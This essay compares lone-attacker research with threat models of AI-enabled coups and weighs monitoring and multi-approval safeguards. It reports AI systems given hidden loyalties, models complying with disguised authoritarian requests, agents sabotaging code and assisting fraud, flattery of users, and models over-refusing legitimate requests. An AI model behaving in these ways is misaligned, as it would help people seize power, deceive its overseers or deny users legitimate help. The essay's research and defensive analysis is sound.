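If the need for accomplices keeps some people out of political violence, more of them should attack when that need disappears. Three past shifts offer a rough test: the American far right's turn away from organisations in the 1990s, the Islamic State's use of attackers it had never met, and the wave of independent Palestinian attacks that began in 2015. In each case, a rise in lone attacks could mean that new kinds of people had started to attack, or that people who would once have joined a group were now attacking without one.

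### Leaderless resistance

In 1992 Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader from Texas, published an essay called "Leaderless Resistance". He wanted white supremacists to fight the US government as individuals or in tiny cells, without a headquarters or shared orders. Garfinkel explains that informers can't easily betray such a movement, because its cells don't communicate with one another. In *The White Power Movement From Reagan to Trump*, an interview with Wiener, the historian Kathleen Belew says the strategy was meant to make infiltration and prosecution harder.

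The far right dropped organisations because policing had made them dangerous to belong to, not because its followers had changed. Kaplan (2022), in *No Longer Alone*, says that the radical right adopted Beam's strategy out of necessity, and that the strategy became practical only once home computers were common.

*Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (Hamm and Spaaij, 2015) has the best figures on how American lone attackers changed. Its strict definition excludes anyone who belonged to a group at the time, and its analysis omits police sting operations.

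| | 1940–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | 38 | 45 |
| Attacks | 171 | 45 |
| People killed | 98 | 55 |
| Sympathy with an organised extremist group | 63% | 42% |
| Both a personal and a political grievance | 79% | 80% |
| Announced their intentions beforehand | 84% | 76% |

In the earlier period, lone attackers most often became radicalised in an extremist group that they later left. In the later period, online networks, workplaces and the mass media replaced such groups. This is some evidence that a different kind of person was acting, since a group had once accepted each former member. But the mixture of personal and political grievance hardly changed, so the newcomers may have had much the same motives as earlier attackers.

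The data don't isolate Beam's strategy, because they cover every cause and divide the cases at 2001 rather than 1992, although more than half of the attackers were right-wing or anti-government. Hamm and Spaaij found more mental illness among lone attackers than among members of terrorist groups, but their main findings about change over time concern ties, targets and weapons.

Leaderless resistance was also less effective than Beam had hoped. FDD (2010), an American think tank, reports that several attempts at it failed because of errors. One prominent advocate, Alex Curtis, led a small cell in San Diego that the FBI and local police began investigating in 1998. Defense One's *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (2019) calls the strategy a failed approach that the internet had given a second chance. It doubts that scattered massacres help the white nationalist cause, since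 they can provoke revulsion, as McVeigh's bombing did.

Without an organisation, nobody can hold an attacker to the movement's priorities. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a young gunman who regarded Jews as his main enemy but attacked the gay community. He wrote that he had dabbled in all sorts of ideologies until 2019.

### Sent by the Islamic State, or only inspired by it

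Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) describe in *Lone Actor Terrorism* how the Islamic State moved from directing attacks in Western Europe to inspiring them. This shift is a better test than the American one because the directed and inspired attacks took place in the same few years and for the same cause.

Corner and Gill compared attackers from 2014 to 2016 and found a recorded psychiatric history in none of the 15 sent by the Islamic State and in 34% of the 61 it had inspired. The 34% is only slightly above the rate in the general population, so the inspired attackers were not especially disordered. It is more unusual that none of the attackers the group had sent had a recorded history.

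One would expect this if the Islamic State had screened the operatives it sent. A group that only publishes appeals for violence has less reason to be selective, because it loses little if a follower proves unreliable. A senior officer in London's Metropolitan Police said the Islamic State was actively trying to recruit people with mental health problems.

But nearly all 15 belonged to two plots. It is also hard to decide who counts as inspired. Esteban Santiago-Ruiz killed five people at Fort Lauderdale airport in January 2017. Two months earlier he had told the FBI that the US government controlled his mind and made him watch Islamic State videos. After the attack he said he had acted for the Islamic State, which never claimed him. Corner and Gill think he looks more like an ordinary mass murderer than a terrorist.

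If the Islamic State had not existed, Santiago-Ruiz might have killed the same people and given another reason. Some of the apparent change in perpetrators may therefore reflect changes in what disturbed attackers say and how others classify them. Counts of terrorists also wrongly exclude some people with disorders. French and German authorities classified several attackers who had shouted Islamic slogans as psychiatric cases rather than terrorists.

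The number of lone attacks did rise in these years. Alruqi (2026), in *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, found 109 knife attacks by lone actors in a worldwide database covering 1970 to 2020, and 93 of them were from 2014 onwards. Three-quarters of the 109 were in Western Europe or North America. Even so, lone actors carried out only 8% of the world's terrorist knife attacks from 2014 to 2020.

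### The Palestinian attacks of 2015 to 2017

The Palestinian shift was the most abrupt of the three. During the second intifada, the uprising of the early 2000s, organisations arranged almost every suicide bombing, and only one bomber is known to have tried on his own initiative. Most of the attackers in the wave of stabbings and car-rammings that began in October 2015 acted without an organisation.

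Weissbrod (2018), in *"Lone Wolf" Terrorists*, collected data on 420 people who carried out or attempted 363 attacks between then and the end of 2017. Only 38 of them had known links to an organisation. She compared the 420 with 123 suicide attackers from the second intifada:

| | Suicide attackers, 2000–2006 | Attackers, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 21.2 | 22.1 |
| Married | 8% | 16% |
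| Dropped out of school | 7% | 43% |
| Some university education | 19% | 35% |
| Distance from home to target | 30 km | 13 km |

About a fifth of the new attackers were women, which Weissbrod considers the most prominent difference from earlier terrorists. Only 13% had a criminal past, compared with 96% in another sample of 150 Palestinian terrorists active between 1987 and 2002. The 96% figure may be so high partly because of how researchers found those earlier cases.

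The rise in school dropouts fits Bueno de Mesquita's theory that organisations screen volunteers for ability. But Weissbrod had no education data for 62% of the new attackers. The apparent rise in university education reversed when she allowed for other traits, so only the dropout result consistently supports the theory.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the method of attack also changed. A suicide bomber had to get deep into Israel without attracting attention, while a man with a kitchen knife could attack the nearest checkpoint. Organisations may have preferred educated bombers because the task was difficult. In that case, the differences in the table reflect the type of attack as well as the way attackers were recruited.

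Social media had also spread by 2015, and attacks seem to have encouraged imitation. After each one, the risk of another peaked at about 30–40% for three days. Israeli security services responded by searching for suspects online. This meant that policing had changed as well as the attackers, and policing affected who succeeded.

#### How many were troubled?

Two studies of this wave give very different figures for mental health problems. Merari and Ganor found signs of disorder or suicidality in two-thirds of the prisoners they examined. Weissbrod recorded personal or mental problems in 37 of the 420 attackers she studied, or 9%.

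Weissbrod suggests that troubled attackers were more likely to end up in prison, where Merari and Ganor found their sample. Her figures don't support this. The police stopped 22% of the troubled attackers beforehand and 23% of the others. Fewer of the troubled attackers died in the attack (38%, compared with 48% of the rest), but that would raise their share only from 9% of all attackers to about 10% of survivors. A much more likely explanation is that psychologists who interview someone for hours learn things that newspapers don't report.

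Shragai (2018) reports in *Study finds surprising reason behind most terrorist attacks* that ideology influenced the decision to attack for 60% of the youths, 28% of the men and 11% of the women interviewed. Family problems were an especially common motive among the women. One woman reportedly asked a checkpoint guard to kill her, and he shot and wounded her only when she came at him with a knife. Merari told Shragai that Islam forbids suicide, but that many people around the attackers approved of dying in an attack.

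For people like her, an attack was a substitute for suicide. She probably would not have appeared in any organisation's records. This is the best evidence in any of the three cases that new people were acting. But survivors have reasons to misrepresent their motives. The criminologist Michal Morag says many gained status, money or a partner because of what they had done, and came to speak of themselves as part of the Palestinian people.

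However, Merari's earlier tests had also found suicidal tendencies in 40% of the would-be bombers whom organisations had recruited. The kind of suicidal young man who might have gone to a recruiter in 2002 might have attacked with a kitchen knife in 2016. The women and school dropouts look like new entrants, but the suicidal men may have been the same sort of people organisations had recruited earlier.

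Researchers cannot fully separate the two explanations without knowing which lone attackers had approached an organisation and how it responded, and none of these studies records that.

### What acting alone costs

Lone attackers have to do everything themselves, while an organisation, as Lawfare's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* points out, can divide up the work of choosing a target, gathering supplies and carrying out the attack. Dwight Watson failed to do all this alone. In 2003 he drove a tractor to Washington and threatened to set off explosives near the National Mall, but he surrendered after two days and turned out to have no weapons.

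According to Nottingham Trent University, 30% of lone attackers in England and Wales completed their plans, compared with 40% of those in pairs and 41% of those in groups. The police and security services stopped most plots of all three kinds. Lone attackers were more likely to signal their intentions online, which may have made some of them easier to catch.

The gap between 30% and 41% is not strong evidence. These percentages represent about 13 of 44 lone attackers and 32 of 79 group actors, and a difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in four. The study also covers only convicted people, so it leaves out anyone who died in a completed attack. It counts people rather than plots, so one successful plot by a large cell adds several successes to the group total.

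American data show a similar pattern. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes between 1990 and 2021 and found that 70% of plots failed. Perpetrators with denser networks were more likely to succeed. The success rate fell from 48% in the 1990s to 25% in the most recent decade, so plots have become harder to carry out overall.

#### Why lone attacks are deadlier in the United States

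The political scientist Brian Phillips compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. He reports in *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly* (Good Authority, 2016) that the average group attack killed almost one person and the average lone attack about half as many. War on the Rocks cites a similar contrast from Spaaij's data, with 0.62 deaths per lone attack and 1.6 per terrorist attack of any kind. In the United States, however, lone attacks are usually deadlier than group attacks.

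*Deadlier in the U.S.* (Phillips, 2015) attributes the American exception to strong counterterrorism. The FBI can follow an organisation across state lines and monitor its communications, which makes large group attacks hard to carry out. A lone attacker who tells nobody gives the authorities much less to intercept. On this account, American lone attackers look deadly partly because the groups they are compared with face so many obstacles, not because they are especially capable.

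That can't be the whole explanation, because American lone attackers also kill more people than lone attackers elsewhere. Phillips suggests that this could be due to easier access to high-capacity weapons, imitation of other mass shootings, or some other cultural difference. Access to weapons seems the most plausible of these, since a gun lets one untrained person do what would otherwise require several people or a bomb.

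Intentions also affect the comparison, because many group attacks aim to destroy property or make a threat, which lowers the average number of deaths. Turner, Chermak and Freilich therefore looked only at 230 American extremist attacks in which somebody died. For every death in a lone attack, there were about 0.6 deaths in an attack by a formal or informal group, though most of the differences in deaths were marginal. When they counted the injured as well, the figure for groups fell to about 0.3. But a sample of fatal attacks leaves out every lone attacker who killed nobody, so it makes lone attackers look deadlier than they are if they fail more often than groups.

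Jensen and colleagues found that lone offenders were more than twice as likely as others to attempt a mass-casualty crime, one intended to kill or injure at least four people. This helps reconcile the results, because lone attackers in the United States may succeed less often than groups but are more likely to try to kill many people, and they can easily get the weapons to do it.

In Alruqi's data on knife attacks, groups killed a larger share of their victims than lone attackers did. Lone attackers killed about one person for every three they wounded, while groups killed 2.7 for every one they wounded. Group members who kidnap a victim or attack together can make sure that he dies. The group figure also includes massacres in the Algerian civil war and the Rwandan genocide, so it exaggerates how much deadlier a few accomplices would make a stabbing in a European city.

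It is less clear whether American lone attacks have become deadlier. Hamm and Spaaij concluded in 2015 that they had not, although the deaths they counted rose from 3 a year in the 1990s to 4.2 a year between 2001 and 2013. The number of wounded fell from about 18 to 10 a year. PBS nevertheless titled a later news report on their work *Lone Wolf Attacks Are Becoming More Common and More Deadly*.

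#### Does a disorder make an attacker less capable?

The evidence doesn't support the idea that lone attackers complete fewer plots because of their higher rate of mental disorder. Corner and Gill had earlier found that lone attackers with a disorder were at least as careful and as harmful as those without one, and Weissbrod's figures broadly agree. In her data, attackers with known mental health problems injured an average of 0.9 people each, compared with 1.3 for the rest, and both groups killed an average of 0.2. The difference in injuries was not statistically significant, nor was the tiny difference in how often the police stopped them. However, her data included fewer than 40 attackers with known problems, so she could have missed a moderate effect.

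Experience seems to matter more than diagnosis to whether an attack succeeds. *Who is the lone terrorist?* (Perry, Hasisi and Perry, 2018) studied people who carried out vehicle attacks in Israel and the West Bank. The attackers had no distinctive social profile, but those with a history of lawbreaking or relevant training were more likely to succeed.

All these studies leave out people who were too confused to plan an attack, because they never attempted one. The attackers with a disorder are therefore the ones who could still function. Almost all the attacks were also simple. They show that a disorder need not stop a person from using a gun, a knife or a car, but provide very little evidence about whether a person with a disorder could complete a project that takes months of skilled work.

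### Amodei's argument about ability and motive

AI is the newest substitute for an accomplice. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that mass destruction has been rare because it takes both ability and motive, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has years of scientific training, a disciplined personality and a career to lose. A person who wants to kill at random usually has none of these. Amodei fears that AI could give such a person the skills to make the weapon.

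The argument has a simple arithmetical form:

people who could and would attack = population × share with the motive × share of those who have the ability

Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants to cause mass death. If one in 10,000 of them has the ability, the expected number who could do it is 0.8. If AI raises that share to one in 100, the expected number becomes 80, although nobody's motives have changed. These figures are illustrative, and most of the 80 might never try, or might fail. But they show why Amodei worries about a change in ability even if dangerous people are extremely rare.

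Amodei accepts that there are exceptions. He mentions Kaczynski, a mathematician, Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum was an organisation with trained scientists, so it combined skill and motive without AI.

Ability and motive may be less opposed than Amodei thinks. Weissbrod describes independent attackers who were students or graduates, many of them in engineering or accounting. Very few such people could make a biological weapon, but they show that education and prospects don't reliably prevent someone from wanting to kill. If the two traits are less opposed, other obstacles must explain more of the rarity of catastrophic attacks, and AI might not remove those obstacles.

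Getting materials is one such obstacle. Hamm and Spaaij counted 234 people killed or wounded by American lone bombers before the September 11 attacks and only six afterwards. They suggest that stricter controls on bomb-making materials after the Oklahoma City bombing may explain the fall. Instructions of every kind became much easier to find over the same years, so better information didn't make up for the difficulty of getting supplies, at least for explosives.

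The internet was supposed to replace the help of a group, but so far it has done so poorly. Research for the UK government on convicted extremists found that attackers radicalised mainly online were the least successful and the most likely to be caught while planning. Amodei argues convincingly that a chatbot, unlike a web page, can guide someone through a long task, point out mistakes and help when something goes wrong. He reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested its models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas.

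This evidence measures ability in tests, and it comes from a company that sells the systems it is warning about. It doesn't show that many violent people would use the ability. Most lone attackers have chosen simple weapons and killed few people or none, and many wanted to punish a particular enemy or to die. The counterargument is that they chose simple weapons because those were what they could manage. Jensen and colleagues found that mass-casualty plots have surged and are now the most common type of terrorist plot in the United States, though the threshold of four victims is far below the numbers Amodei has in mind.

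### Attackers who used chatbots

Documented cases so far look much less dramatic than Amodei's scenario. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information for the attack. He left notes complaining about the state of the country, but the FBI described the case as a suicide by a veteran struggling with post-traumatic stress disorder. He already had military training, so he is a poor example of an unskilled person made capable by AI.

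In May 2025 Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. He believed that people should not be brought into the world without their consent. According to an FBI affidavit, he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors also accused Daniel Park, who shared his views, of sending him materials for the bomb, but Park died in custody before he could be tried. If the accusation was correct, Bartkus still relied on another person for supplies, even though he could get information from a chatbot.

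Both men could have found information elsewhere, and it is unclear from either case how much the chatbot improved their plans. It may have saved them a few hours of searching, and it may also have let them avoid asking someone who would have become suspicious. That matters because relatives and friends often learn of a lone attacker's plans.

The company that runs a chatbot can also become suspicious of a user. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The attack isn't known to have been political. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. The company said it had considered telling the police, but decided that the account showed no credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone.

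## Would the same pattern hold if AI let one person seize power?

A lone attacker can kill people without help, but taking over a country has always required other people's help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let one person do it alone, even in an established democracy. If that is right, the research on lone attackers might give a hint about who would try.

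The argument runs as follows:

1. Seizing a country, and keeping hold of it, has required many willing people.
2. Some people who want power fail to get it because others refuse to help them.
3. Advanced AI could do the work that those others would have done.
4. People whom others would once have stopped could therefore succeed.

Research on lone attackers bears only on the claim that some people are stopped because others refuse to help them, and on the idea, often paired with it, that the people refused are unusual in their personality or mental health. It can't show how many people a coup takes or what AI will be able to do.

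The link between lone attackers and a person who uses AI to seize power is only an analogy so far. Forethought's report draws on studies of coups, civil–military relations and democratic backsliding, but cites no research on lone attackers. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, come closest to connecting the two. They point out that psychopathy strongly predicts murder and infer that such traits probably also contribute to large-scale atrocities, but they don't compare people who act alone with people who act in groups.

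### How many people does a coup need?

Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's report treats this dependence as a natural limit on power, but some of its examples seem to show that a small group can seize power. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 were enough in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

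Some coup plotters have had to win over only ten people, about the size of the terrorist cell that attacked Paris in 2015. They succeeded because everyone else stayed out of the way, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion, inertia or a belief that the coup was popular. A coup may need only a few active helpers, but it also needs many people not to resist and officials who keep working afterwards.

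Mature democracies rarely have coups, according to the report, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The expectation probably matters as much as the loyalty, because even a soldier who would like to join a coup has a good reason to refuse if he thinks nobody else will join.

AI could remove the need for these people in three ways. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who controls AI development could give systems a hidden loyalty that would persist after an army or ministry started using them. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a conventional coup. All three depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts. The first two also depend on governments or armies handing over much of their work to AI,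 and every army still relies on soldiers.

According to the report, a plotter might also unknowingly use AI systems with aims of their own, which could help him gain power and then take it from him. If he had already got rid of his human helpers, he would have few people left to warn him.

### Do people refuse the plan or the person?

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order. In its report, Forethought cites this episode, known as the Saturday Night Massacre, and describes human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power.

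Both men who resigned had been willing to work for Nixon, and they objected to the order rather than to his personality. If most people who refuse do so for similar reasons, AI that made their refusals irrelevant would help every kind of plotter equally. There might be many more coups, but the people behind them would be no more unusual than before.

The research on lone attackers matters if people also refuse because of who is asking, and some evidence suggests they do. Schuurman and Carthy found poor social skills far more often among lone actors than among group actors. In Finland, serious offenders with psychosis were less likely than others to have had accomplices.

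But members of an extremist group have already accepted the idea of violence, so they mainly have to judge the newcomer. An army officer approached by a plotter has to judge the plan first, and most officers in a democracy would presumably refuse it no matter who asked. The personal traits of the person asking therefore probably account for a smaller share of refusals in coups than in terrorism.

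### Who could try?

Almost anyone can attempt an attack with a knife or a car, but in Forethought's view the people best placed to seize power with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. If there are 5,000 such people in the world, and they become lone attackers at the European rate of roughly one person in 130 million each year, the group would produce one lone attacker every 26,000 years. Whatever turns someone into a lone attacker is far too rare to matter among so few people, unless their careers make it much more common among them.

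Careers seem to select against the traits that stand out in lone attackers. A person who is isolated, has poor social skills or often loses touch with reality is unlikely to end up running an army or a large company, because each promotion depends on other people. Someone in a position to replace his colleagues with AI would usually have spent decades winning people's support. Hereditary rulers are an exception, since nobody has to choose them.

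However, access might spread, since a hacker could steal a powerful system or a senior engineer could plant a hidden loyalty in one. Such an engineer wouldn't need to be popular, which makes him the candidate most like a lone attacker. Forethought's report mentions senior employees but describes executives as the greater danger. Planting a loyalty without colleagues noticing is currently very hard, while an executive might one day have AI do all the work.

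The report also argues that if everyone had equally powerful AI, people could keep one another in check. An isolated man with the same AI as everyone else might do a lot of damage, as Amodei fears, but he would have trouble ruling anyone.

### Attacking and ruling

Many lone attackers want to punish an enemy or to die, and an attack can achieve either in a few minutes. A person who seizes a country then has to run it, which includes paying an army and settling disputes between ministers. Someone too disorganised to keep a job might be able to carry out a stabbing, but he wouldn't hold power for long.

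Forethought replies that AI could also do the work of ruling. Once in power, a leader could replace even his closest allies with AI systems. Strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and he might stay in power indefinitely. An AI adviser might also supply the patience and planning that an impulsive leader lacks.

This reply works only if AI can do nearly everything a state does, which is a much stronger assumption than that it can help someone win one battle. The less AI can do, the more a ruler needs people willing to work for him.

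The analogy seems to hold better for ideology. A group needs a doctrine its members can agree on, and so does a government that depends on people. A ruler who depended only on machines could govern by beliefs that made sense to nobody else.

Rulers already have some of this freedom. Althaus and Baumann observe that Khrushchev and Gorbachev did much less harm than Stalin while broadly sharing his ideology, and that malevolent leaders can develop an existing doctrine into something worse. But nobody has shown that lone attackers hold stranger beliefs than group members, so this part of the analogy is based on how groups work rather than on data about attackers.

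### Malevolent traits and mental disorder

The usual worry about rulers concerns character more than illness. Althaus and Baumann call someone malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- *Machiavellianism* is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
- *Narcissism* is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a craving for admiration.
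- *Psychopathy* combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt.
- *Sadism* is pleasure in other people's suffering.

These traits overlap with mental disorder but are not the same thing, though a clinician may diagnose an extreme case as antisocial or narcissistic personality disorder. Depression and schizophrenia don't make people sadistic, and Althaus and Baumann argue that the most dangerous malevolent people usually go undiagnosed. Such people have decent mental health, good impulse control, charisma and social skills, so they have no reason to see a therapist and rarely end up in prison.

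Althaus and Baumann make the same point with a standard psychopathy checklist. One part covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. They think someone who scores high only on the first part is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both. Such a person is nearly the opposite of a man with psychosis and few friends.

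Antisocial personality disorder was more common among the Finnish offenders who had accomplices. If the need for partners doesn't screen out callous people in ordinary crime, it may not do so in politics either.

Hitler, Stalin and Mao, the main examples Althaus and Baumann give, had many willing helpers. People can only refuse someone for a trait they notice, and Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's sincerity for far too long, while Harry Truman had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. These cases weaken the argument that AI would allow a worse kind of ruler to take power, because the worst kind had already taken power without it.

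The historical evidence has limits. None of these men took a personality test, and Althaus and Baumann accept that historians may find dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also cite research suggesting that power itself corrupts, which would mean that some of the men's malevolence developed after they rose to power.

A person's close colleagues may judge his character better than foreign statesmen do. Althaus and Baumann suggest asking his peers and former associates, because a clever person can lie on a questionnaire. If AI systems replaced those associates, there would be fewer people to ask.

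### What losing collaborators would do to the mix

In the filtering model, the need for recruits makes traits that put recruits off less common among the plotters who can go ahead, and traits that attract recruits more common. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who would like to seize power, 100 have a trait that puts recruits off, 100 have a trait that attracts them, and 800 have neither. Each person asked has a 20% chance of agreeing to join a plotter with neither trait, 10% if the plotter has the off-putting trait and 30% if the plotter has the attractive one. Plotters can ask only one person for each place. The table shows how many plotters of each type could go ahead, with their share of the total in brackets.

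| | Three recruits needed | One recruit needed | No recruits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-putting | 0.1 (1%) | 10 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Attractive | 2.7 (29%) | 30 (15%) | 100 (10%) |
| Neither | 6.4 (70%) | 160 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Total | 9.2 | 200 | 1,000 |

Once plotters no longer need recruits, the share of off-putting people among those who could go ahead rises from 1% to 10%, while the share of attractive people falls from 29% to 10%. If malevolent people are often good at attracting followers, the average plotter would become less malevolent. But the number of attractive plotters who could go ahead would still rise from about three to 100, and that number matters more to a country than the average plotter's character.

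The figures are invented, and they overstate the rise in off-putting plotters because most such people would never get access to the necessary AI. Plotters might also still need some recruits. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Hadshar describes a future where a handful of oligarchs secretly control American political decisions and most people go along with it because they are getting rich. The oligarchs would still have to tolerate one another, so some filtering would remain.

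AI could also change who wants to try. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, suggests that a person who seized power would probably be self-obsessed and high in dark traits. This selection would come from who is willing to seize power, so it would occur whether or not that person needed help.

A conventional coup is extremely dangerous for the plotters, which must put off many people who aren't reckless or desperate. If AI made success likely, cautious people might be tempted too. Forethought's coup report predicts that many would be opportunists who act only if they happen to find power within reach. The average person who seized power with AI could then be more ordinary than the average coup leader of the past.

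It is harder to predict how such a person would rule. Forethought argues in a research note that someone with secure power and plenty of everything has less reason to mistreat others, so a merely selfish ruler might behave better once nobody could threaten him. Security and plenty would not give a sadist, or someone bent on revenge, a reason to stop. Ministers and generals can sometimes restrain a ruler like that, but with AI he would no longer need them. Losing that restraint may well matter more than any change in who attempts a coup.

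### Would AI systems refuse instead?

A plotter who replaced his helpers with AI would need the AI to cooperate, so developers could try to build models that refuse to help. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. In some requests, a user wanted to take power from someone else, in settings from workplaces to governments. The models refused 23.6% of these requests. The rate was 13.8% when an individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would.

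The models helped more often than not, even when a society stood to lose. But the requests didn't specify any method, and taking power from someone can be legitimate, as when a person seeks their boss's job or a competitor's licence. These rates therefore don't show how often a model would help with a coup. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have changed some answers.

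Differences between models may matter more than the average refusal rate. Across all the requests about shifting power, one model refused 1.0% and another 35.1%, so a user refused by one model can try another. A plotter who approaches people takes a much bigger risk, because anyone who says no can go to the police. Models refused users who already had a dominant position slightly more often overall, but Martorell and colleagues could not detect this effect for power grabs alone.

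Andy Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested how AI models respond to authoritarian requests. Some leading models refused when Hall asked openly, but all of them complied when he disguised the request. Forethought's coup report warns that someone with enough computing power could search systematically for arguments that would persuade military AI systems to go along with a coup.

AI could also help a plotter recruit people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, examined whether models would try to persuade users on topics as harmful as terrorism recruitment. GPT and Claude models almost never tried on the extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, complied with almost any request. The test didn't measure whether the models convinced anyone. Still, an off-putting person with a persuasive model writing for him might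 win followers he couldn't have won face to face.

#### Refusals that protect the people in charge

A model that refuses readily can also hinder resistance. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 versions of various models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time, although in most cases they engaged with the reasons the rule didn't deserve obedience. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes follow-up work in which models again deferred too much to authority when users wanted to evade authoritarian measures like those in Hall's test.

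In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that, among ten models, those developed in China were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They were particularly reluctant to help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government.

The 75.4% and 23.6% figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different requests and different models. Together, though, the studies suggest that many models react more to rule-breaking than to a grab for power. These models might hinder a rebel colonel but do little to stop a president who changed the law first, and they might refuse to help citizens who wanted to resist him.

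#### Insiders and identical copies

Safeguards on public AI models may never apply to the most dangerous people who might try to seize power. Forethought's coup report says that employees of AI companies can already use versions with few safeguards, and that a chief executive could demand access with no restrictions or monitoring. Refusal by AI is therefore more likely to stop outsiders, including anyone who resembles a lone attacker, than the people best placed to succeed.

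Copies of the same model may also all refuse or all comply. Suppose a plot needs 100 soldiers and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 38,000. If 100 copies of one model do the same work and all make the same decision, that chance is 90%. This uniformity would be an advantage if developers had trained the model to refuse reliably, because the plotter couldn't find a copy that would comply.

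Current models don't seem that reliable. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and coached whistleblowers while working as autonomous agents. A model that coached a whistleblower might expose a coup, while one that assisted fraud might help to hide it. These case studies show what can happen, but not how often.

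### Flattery

A model could refuse to help with a coup and still make a would-be ruler more dangerous by agreeing with him. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* argues that chatbots built to be agreeable and always available could strengthen a grievance someone already has, leaving investigators no recruiter or organisation to intercept. CTC Sentinel (2026) also warns that lone actors could create their own radicalisers.

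Neither of these analysts' warnings measures how chatbots affect people with fixed beliefs. Refusal rates don't measure this either, because a model that refused every request for help with a coup could still assure a suspicious leader that his rivals were plotting against him.

Human colleagues sometimes tell a leader that he is wrong. Dictators' courtiers are not known for this, but even a frightened general has some reason to report that the army is losing, since he may be captured if it loses. An AI adviser whose only goal was to please its user would have no such reason, so it might be worse than the advisers dictators have now.

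### Approvals and monitoring

Governments could also pass laws that restore the need for collaborators. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes requiring several independent authorisations before military AI systems take any extreme action. Forethought's coup report suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only when several people approve, and that courts might have a veto.

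A leader is much more likely to get his way if he needs only one person's approval rather than everyone's. Nixon needed one official to obey him, and the third he asked did. Suppose each of three officials has an independent 50% chance of refusing an illegal order. The leader has an 87.5% chance of getting his way if he can keep asking until one agrees, but a 12.5% chance if he needs all three. If he appoints all three himself, their decisions won't be independent, and requiring all of them to agree will protect much less.

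Collaborators might also reveal a plot, and monitoring AI use could replace that safeguard. Family or friends often know what a lone attacker intends. A plotter who works only with AI doesn't have to tell anyone, but the system can record what he asks it to do.

Reviewers would often need to look at many sessions together, because asking for a lobbying strategy is usually innocent, and so is looking for software weaknesses, which engineers must find before they can fix them. Forethought's coup report recommends that reviewers compare a user's pattern of activity with his official duties. It also recommends that AI companies share usage records for their most powerful systems with several trusted parties, because a chief executive could otherwise pressure the staff checking on him.

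According to the report, a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. The hope is that they would still prevent most attempts, because someone who would seize power if it were easy might not go to the trouble of dismantling them first.
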